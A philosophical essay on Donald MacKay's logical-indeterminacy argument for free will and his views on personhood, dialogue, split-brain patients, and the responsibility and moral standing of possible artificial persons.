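In 1978, William Hasker concentrated on the adjusted description. He proposed that Anna make a prediction, calculate how hearing it would affect Ben, revise it, and repeat this until further revisions make no significant difference. This is how the breathing predictions approach 16. The result would be accurate enough to predict what Ben does, though not infinitely precise. Fink likewise sees no reason why a powerful enough method could not find a prediction that allows for its own effects, but he admits this is only his intuition.

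Hasker then attacked the fourth step of the argument, where MacKay said that Ben would not be wrong to reject the adjusted description. Hasker objected that Anna has calculated that Ben will accept it, so in a deterministic world he can't do anything else. Rejecting it is logically possible, but so is turning into a toad, which Ben also can't do.

MacKay replied that he had asked whether the grounds for the prediction would be equally sound whether or not Ben believed it, not what Ben could in practice believe. The grounds would not be equally sound. MacKay added that Anna can calculate in physical terms without Ben's reasons, but this does not show that the reasons play no role at their own level. Ben can likewise decide without her data.

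This reply preserves the logic but undermines freedom. MacKay had defined a free choice in his 1974 book *The Clockwork Image*, and Coghill's thesis divides the definition into four conditions: (1) the decision will not happen unless the person makes it; (2) the person is in a position to make it; (3) no complete specification of the outcome exists that the person would be correct to accept as inevitable; and (4) the person could falsify any such specification if they knew it. Coghill points out that the adjusted case fails the fourth condition, because Ben would be logically correct to reject D* but is unable to do so.

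Incomplete predictions cause another problem for MacKay. Suppose Ben loves tea and has ordered it every morning for 20 years. Anna can hand him a card that reads only "You will order tea", and the prediction will be true whether he believes it, doubts it or never reads it. By MacKay's test, the prediction has an unconditional claim to Ben's assent, so his most characteristic choice counts as his least free. MacKay could reply that his argument concerns only complete descriptions, and that any complete description would still be wrong about something in Ben's brain. But then Ben's freedom would depend on details of his brain that have nothing to do with the tea.

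Hasker's final objection was that MacKay's test is too easy to pass. If beliefs are states of the brain, a complete description of Ben's brain that is equally true whether or not he believes it is a contradiction in terms. It is therefore a tautology that no such description exists, and nobody can derive a substantial claim, such as that Ben is free and responsible, from a tautology. Norman doubts whether "tautology" is the right word, but the objection still has force because the test cannot distinguish between one believer and another. Someone who orders coffee because a hypnotist planted the command also has beliefs, so no complete description of his brain would bind him either, yet few people would hold him responsible for the order.

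### Coghill's repair

Coghill thinks that Hasker came close to the fundamental flaw, which he identifies as a modal fallacy, a mistake about what is necessary. Using □ for "necessarily", two claims are easy to confuse:

- Necessarily, if B then A: □(B → A)
- If B, then necessarily A: B → □A

It is necessarily true that if Ben is a bachelor, he is unmarried. It does not follow that Ben, being a bachelor, is necessarily unmarried, since he could have married last year.

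In the café, B is the brain state that Anna observes and A is Ben's ordering tea. Coghill argues that MacKay treats A itself as inevitable for Anna but not for Ben. But even for Anna, only the whole conditional, "if B then A", is inevitable. Ben ought to accept the conditional too. If Anna tells him her prediction, he is no longer in state B, so the conditional remains true but doesn't apply to him. This comes close to Watkins's amendment, and it removes the need to say that truth differs between Anna and Ben.

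A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion, so Coghill restates MacKay's in terms of possible worlds, complete ways things might have gone. In a world where nobody tells Ben the prediction, he orders tea, and his order is determined. In a world where Anna tells him, his brain is in a different state, and Coghill holds that his future there remains open. It is therefore not true in every possible world that Ben orders tea, so his ordering it is not necessary, even under strict determinism.

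The repaired argument avoids the fallacy but establishes very little. If Ben drops his cup, it hits the floor in this world but not in a world where somebody catches it, so its hitting the floor is not necessary in this sense either, yet nobody concludes that the cup is free. Determinists have always accepted that a different starting point can lead to a different result. Since nobody tells us complete predictions of our choices, Coghill's version counts the choices we really make as determined.

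### An open future and control

MacKay's argument does rule out one excuse, that Ben need not choose his meal because physics has already fixed what he will order. Ben's deliberation is one of the causes of what he orders, and he is not bound to accept any complete account of the next minute in place of making up his mind. Fink reaches much the same practical result without any special logic. He says that while Ben is deliberating, he does not know what he will decide, and that this ignorance is enough to give him real alternatives to consider.

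But responsibility requires control, and control depends on how a choice comes about. Neither the hypnotised man nor the ordinary customer has a prediction that he must accept, but only the customer's own wishes and judgement produce his order. The first two conditions in MacKay's definition, that the decision depends on the person and that he is in a position to make it, come closer to describing this difference. An ordinary compatibilist would give the same two conditions, and they do not depend on logical indeterminacy.

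Besides the stock argument, there are other reasons to think that determinism threatens responsibility. One is the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument, which does not involve prediction. If determinism is true, Ben's order follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before he was born. He has no control over either, so he seems to have no control over what follows from them. Someone who finds this convincing will not change their mind on learning that Ben can't be shown a correct account of his own brain.

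Blame raises a further difficulty because people usually assign it after the act. MacKay accepted that a person, like everyone else, can be bound to accept a complete description of their own past brain state. A defendant could therefore rightly accept a full physical explanation of the crime, and MacKay could reply only that the defendant had not been bound to accept it at the time. *An I Behind the Eye* (1992), an admiring review of MacKay's published Gifford lectures, tentatively disputes whether he had found legitimate grounds for responsibility.

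MacKay might have found better grounds in his own work on the brain. If Ben's self-supervisory system is working normally when he orders his tea, he has a kind of control that the hypnotised man lacks, whether or not anyone could have predicted the order.

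## What makes someone a person, and what follows for an artificial one

MacKay thought other people are special because only they can enter into dialogue with us. We also depend on them for food, money and information, but he thought this was not the ultimate reason we value them. He took the idea about dialogue from the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber, who distinguished I-It relationships, in which we use or observe an object, from I-Thou relationships, in which we address someone who can address us in return.

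Norman describes a 1954 talk in which MacKay distinguished three roles people can take. People in dialogue are fully involved, and detachment gets in their way. A parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle is involved too, but has to stand back a little and watch. A scientist who wants to predict something tries to affect it as little as possible. If we take the scientist's role with other people, we may forget that they are persons. MacKay regarded this as an illusion that we can cure by changing our standpoint. The official who weighs boxers before a match has to treat them as heavy objects, but he doesn't have to keep seeing them that way.

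### Two people in dialogue

Dialogue, in MacKay's sense, requires each person to form a picture of the other's goals and values and to be open to being changed by the other. MacKay argued that when two people do this, their future is open for both of them, even if physical laws determine everything in their brains.

Suppose Anna, the scientist who predicted Ben's order in the café, sits down at his table to discuss where they should go on holiday. She still has her instruments and wants a complete description of his brain over the next minute. Ben is listening to her and adjusting, so his brain embodies a picture of what she wants that depends on what she is thinking. A complete description of his brain would therefore contain details that depend on Anna's thoughts, including her thoughts about the description. She can't assume it will be true regardless of what she thinks of it, and Ben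 would have the same problem with a description of her.

Coghill explains that Anna and Ben would each, in effect, be trying to get a complete picture of their own brain through the other's. A waiter who stayed out of the conversation could in principle have a complete description of both brains. But MacKay held that, for Anna and Ben, the holiday remains undecided until they agree on it together.

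In his Gifford lectures, MacKay applied this to God. If God converses with people, God is a party to the conversation and so can't have the waiter's complete view of it. But a creator who sustains and knows everything must have that view. MacKay inferred that the creator and the God who converses with people can't be the same person, and therefore that God must be more than one person.

The argument about dialogue has the same weaknesses as the argument about a single chooser, and it also applies to things other than persons. Two computer programs that bargain with each other might each model the other's goals and revise their own in response. A complete description of either program would then depend on the state of the other, but this gives us no reason to think either is aware of anything.

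MacKay could accept this. He described dialogue as a union of two or more centres of awareness, and the loop between their brains as only the physical correlate of that union. But then we can't use dialogue to find out whether a machine is a person. We can observe the loop from outside, but we would have to know that the machine was aware before we could call the exchange I-Thou.

MacKay thought that people remain persons when they are alone. Children learn to converse with those who bring them up, and later use the skill to talk to themselves. A castaway wondering whether to build a raft is in dialogue with himself, and his future is open for him until he decides. As a Christian, MacKay also believed that people are most fully persons in dialogue with God. He thought that this needed no extra channel into the brain, because people come to know God by using their ordinary capacities in daily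 life.

### Infants and unconscious patients

A newborn baby can't yet form a picture of anyone's values, and someone in a dreamless sleep isn't talking even to himself. MacKay would hardly have denied that both are persons. He wrote that the people who nurture a child draw out its capacity for dialogue, which implies that the capacity comes before the skill. He also took for granted that Joe Snooks is the same person when he wakes up as when he went to bed. So being a person must depend on having the capacity for dialogue, whether or not one is using it.

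This raises the problem of when the capacity begins and ends. MacKay thought the self-supervisory system, the level at which the brain evaluates its own goals and priorities, was obviously relevant to when personal life begins in the womb and ends in a dying body. In his 1985 paper, he does not specify a stage for either. If he was right that people need this system to be conscious, a doctor would want to know whether it works or could work again. A patient under anaesthetic would still be a person, but one whose system was beyond repair would not, even if machines kept the heart and lungs going.

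That gives doctors something to look for, but it depends on MacKay's tentative suggestion about consciousness. It is also unclear what he should say about a woman with severe dementia who can no longer reflect on her priorities but still feels pain and enjoys company. If dialogue were the only reason to value anyone, she would seem to matter less as her illness progressed. MacKay's view is more plausible as an account of what is special about persons than as a complete account of whom we should care about.

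### Split brains

Split-brain patients are the hardest case for any way of counting persons. To treat epilepsy, surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the band of millions of nerve fibres that connects the left and right halves of the brain. The American neuroscientist Roger Sperry won a Nobel Prize for his work on these patients.

According to Corballis (2010), Sperry found that the patients could not name an object they felt with the left hand, because the information went to the right half of the brain, which could not speak. They also could not tell whether two shapes were the same if one appeared to the left of the point they were looking at and the other to the right. Sperry wrote that each half behaved as if it were "not conscious of cognitive events in the partner hemisphere". Coghill says Sperry suggested that the operation leaves two persons in one skull.

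Norman reports that MacKay and Sperry had worked together occasionally since a conference at the Vatican in the 1960s, and that MacKay did research in Sperry's laboratory in California. MacKay accepted that the operation divides the part of the brain that pursues goals, but doubted that it divides the self-supervisory system.

He and his wife Valerie, also a scientist, tested this in an experiment published in 1982. They reasoned that if there were two persons in the skull, each should be able to set its own priorities and compete with the other. They tried to set the two halves of one patient's brain against each other. The halves did compete, and could also pass information and instructions to each other. But Coghill reports that the competition went only so far before the two came back together. The MacKays saw no sign that each half had its own priorities.

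Coghill adds that they did not regard this as conclusive. They had tested only one patient, and a half of the brain that can't speak has few ways to express disagreement. The nerve pathways that still join the two halves might also explain the patient's unity. The deep central structures that MacKay associated with consciousness lie below the cut. Gazzaniga (1987), in *Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans*, reviewed a wider range of studies and found that the halves shared almost no perceptual information, but the patients' attention remained largely integrated. This is evidence against simply counting each half as a person, though it doesn't show that the patient's experience is as unified as anyone else's.

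The case also requires MacKay to be clearer about dialogue. He allowed that the two halves could carry on a low-level dialogue, yet he did not count them as two persons. He could reply that we all talk to ourselves without becoming two people. But then he was counting persons by the number of self-supervisory systems rather than by whether there was dialogue between them.

### Recognising a person

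We greet strangers without first examining their brains. MacKay held that we recognise another person by making a commitment, which the human appearance demands of us at first sight, rather than by strict deduction from signs that guarantee a person is there. The commitment is sometimes mistaken, as when a visitor to a waxworks asks a policeman the way and discovers that he is made of wax, but what happens next usually confirms it.

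MacKay had set out the conditions for such a commitment more carefully in 1962. Norman explains them with the example of a golfer who calls her favourite club Buster and says that he is grumpy in the mornings and afraid of water. She understands what she is saying, but she has to imagine most of it. For MacKay, we can use such language seriously only if the body shows the right sort of behaviour, under a description that leaves several courses of action open, and if we are rationally able and willing to deal with it as one party to a relationship. The golf club fails the first condition, so although the golfer is willing to chat to it, she is only playing a game.

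MacKay's emphasis on human appearance seems unfair to machines. A wax policeman prompts the commitment, but a conscious machine in a grey cabinet would not. His 1952 advice to imagine the machine as a correspondent would reduce the unfairness. He could also say that appearance creates only a presumption, and a reasonable one, because things that look and move like human beings nearly always have human brains, the only things we know to embody persons.

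MacKay's account of how people confirm their first impression has a subtler bias. We take a stranger's sensible answers as showing that our commitment was justified, but by MacKay's comparison with actors, we should attribute the same answers from a machine to role-playing. He could justify this difference only by appealing to his distinction between following rules and experimenting.

Some later philosophers have defended a role for the human form on other grounds. They argue that our idea of a person is tied to how we grieve for people and feel remorse for harming them. To judge whether someone's expression of grief or remorse is serious, we attend to their tone of voice, facial expression and demeanour. On this view, a machine would have to be capable of much richer relationships than exchanging typed messages before we could seriously call it a person. This is a better criterion than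 appearance alone, since a waxwork has a face but its expression doesn't change in response to us. But a machine might still be conscious without our being able to recognise it.

### Creation and procreation

Some Christians objected that only God can create human beings, so engineers could never make a conscious person. MacKay thought they were confusing creation with procreation. In his view, creation belongs to God, but God has licensed human beings to have children. Parents who understood in detail how a child comes to exist, and could even choose its characteristics through genetic engineering, would still only be having a child. MacKay concluded that anyone who produced a conscious person by more artificial means would be engaged in artificial procreation. He admitted leaving this possibility open with "tongue in cheek", but he saw no theological reason to rule it out.

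The book takes the same position, according to Saunders's review for the American Scientific Affiliation. Saunders reports that MacKay found nothing in Scripture about whether people can engineer other conscious beings, and that a conscious computer would not contradict any essential biblical doctrine about human nature. Clarke, who set out to show that MacKay's conclusions remained valid, agreed that artificial intelligence did not threaten faith.

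MacKay also responded to the worry that artificial intelligence would take the mystery out of human nature. He replied that this confuses awe with the curiosity we feel about a conjuring trick, which ends once we know how the trick was done. Awe is a response to something that we have to accept and can't explain away, such as the fact that we are conscious at all. An engineer who built an artificial person's brain would know exactly how it worked, but MacKay thought that the person's existence would still be a mystery and would demand the same awe as anyone else's.

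MacKay's comparison with having children has a moral consequence that he did not draw. Parents do not own their children, and they have duties to them because they brought them into the world. If making an artificial person is a kind of procreation, its makers would presumably have similar duties to it and would not own it, even if they had paid for the hardware.

### Re-embodiment

MacKay accepted that a person's experience in this world ends when the brain is destroyed, and he did not believe in a soul that leaves the body at death. As a Christian, he hoped for resurrection, which he understood as God giving the same person a new body. Norman quotes the passage of the 1980 book in which MacKay compares this to continuing the same computation on another machine after the first has been destroyed. MacKay meant the comparison only to rebut the claim that someone whose brain no longer exists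 could not possibly live again, and he warned readers not to take it as "an argument for believing in eternal life by analogy with computers".

A new body with the same memories might belong to a mere copy of the original person. MacKay agreed that reproducing someone's behaviour would not guarantee that the result was the same person. According to Norman, he believed that only the Creator's will determines whether someone is the same person, whether they wake up in the morning or in another world. This answer will not satisfy people who do not share his faith.

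MacKay later became less comfortable with the computer comparison. In 1979 he wrote that the fate of our present bodies was "of no consequence", but in a 1984 paper he insisted that "matter matters". He argued that the brain settles what to do next partly by physical experiment, and that every experience changes its tissue. An engineer can move an equation from one digital computer to another, but nobody could separate a person from a particular brain so easily. The machines easiest to restore on new hardware are therefore the digital rule-followers, which MacKay saw no reason to regard as persons. A machine that worked by physical experiment, as he thought brains do, would be tied to its own materials as closely as we are to ours.

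### The responsibility and standing of artificial agents

MacKay's argument about responsibility doesn't obviously depend on biology. Nerve cells matter to it only because they embody Ben's beliefs, and an artificial brain that embodied them would serve equally well. MacKay did not apply the argument to artificial agents in his 1985 paper, but if it shows that human beings are responsible, it should show the same for an artificial person.

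The argument would not make today's machines responsible merely because they are complicated. It concerns what someone would be correct to believe, so it applies only to something that can hold beliefs. Saving a description of a computer's memory in that same memory also changes what it describes, but we don't hold the computer responsible as a result. Responsibility also depends on control. An artificial person whose maker had fixed all its priorities would be much like a man acting under hypnosis, and it might be better to blame the maker. An artificial person that could evaluate and change its priorities would have a stronger claim that its choices were its own.

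MacKay valued persons because they can take part in dialogue, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist, so an artificial person would have the same moral standing as a human one. But neither MacKay's 1985 paper nor Saunders's review of the book contains a theory of machine rights. MacKay did not discuss whether an owner might switch an artificial person off, or what we would owe to a machine that might be conscious. With human beings, he accepted the risk of occasionally mistaking a waxwork dummy for a person, which is embarrassing but harmless. He did not say whether we should accept the same risk with machines.
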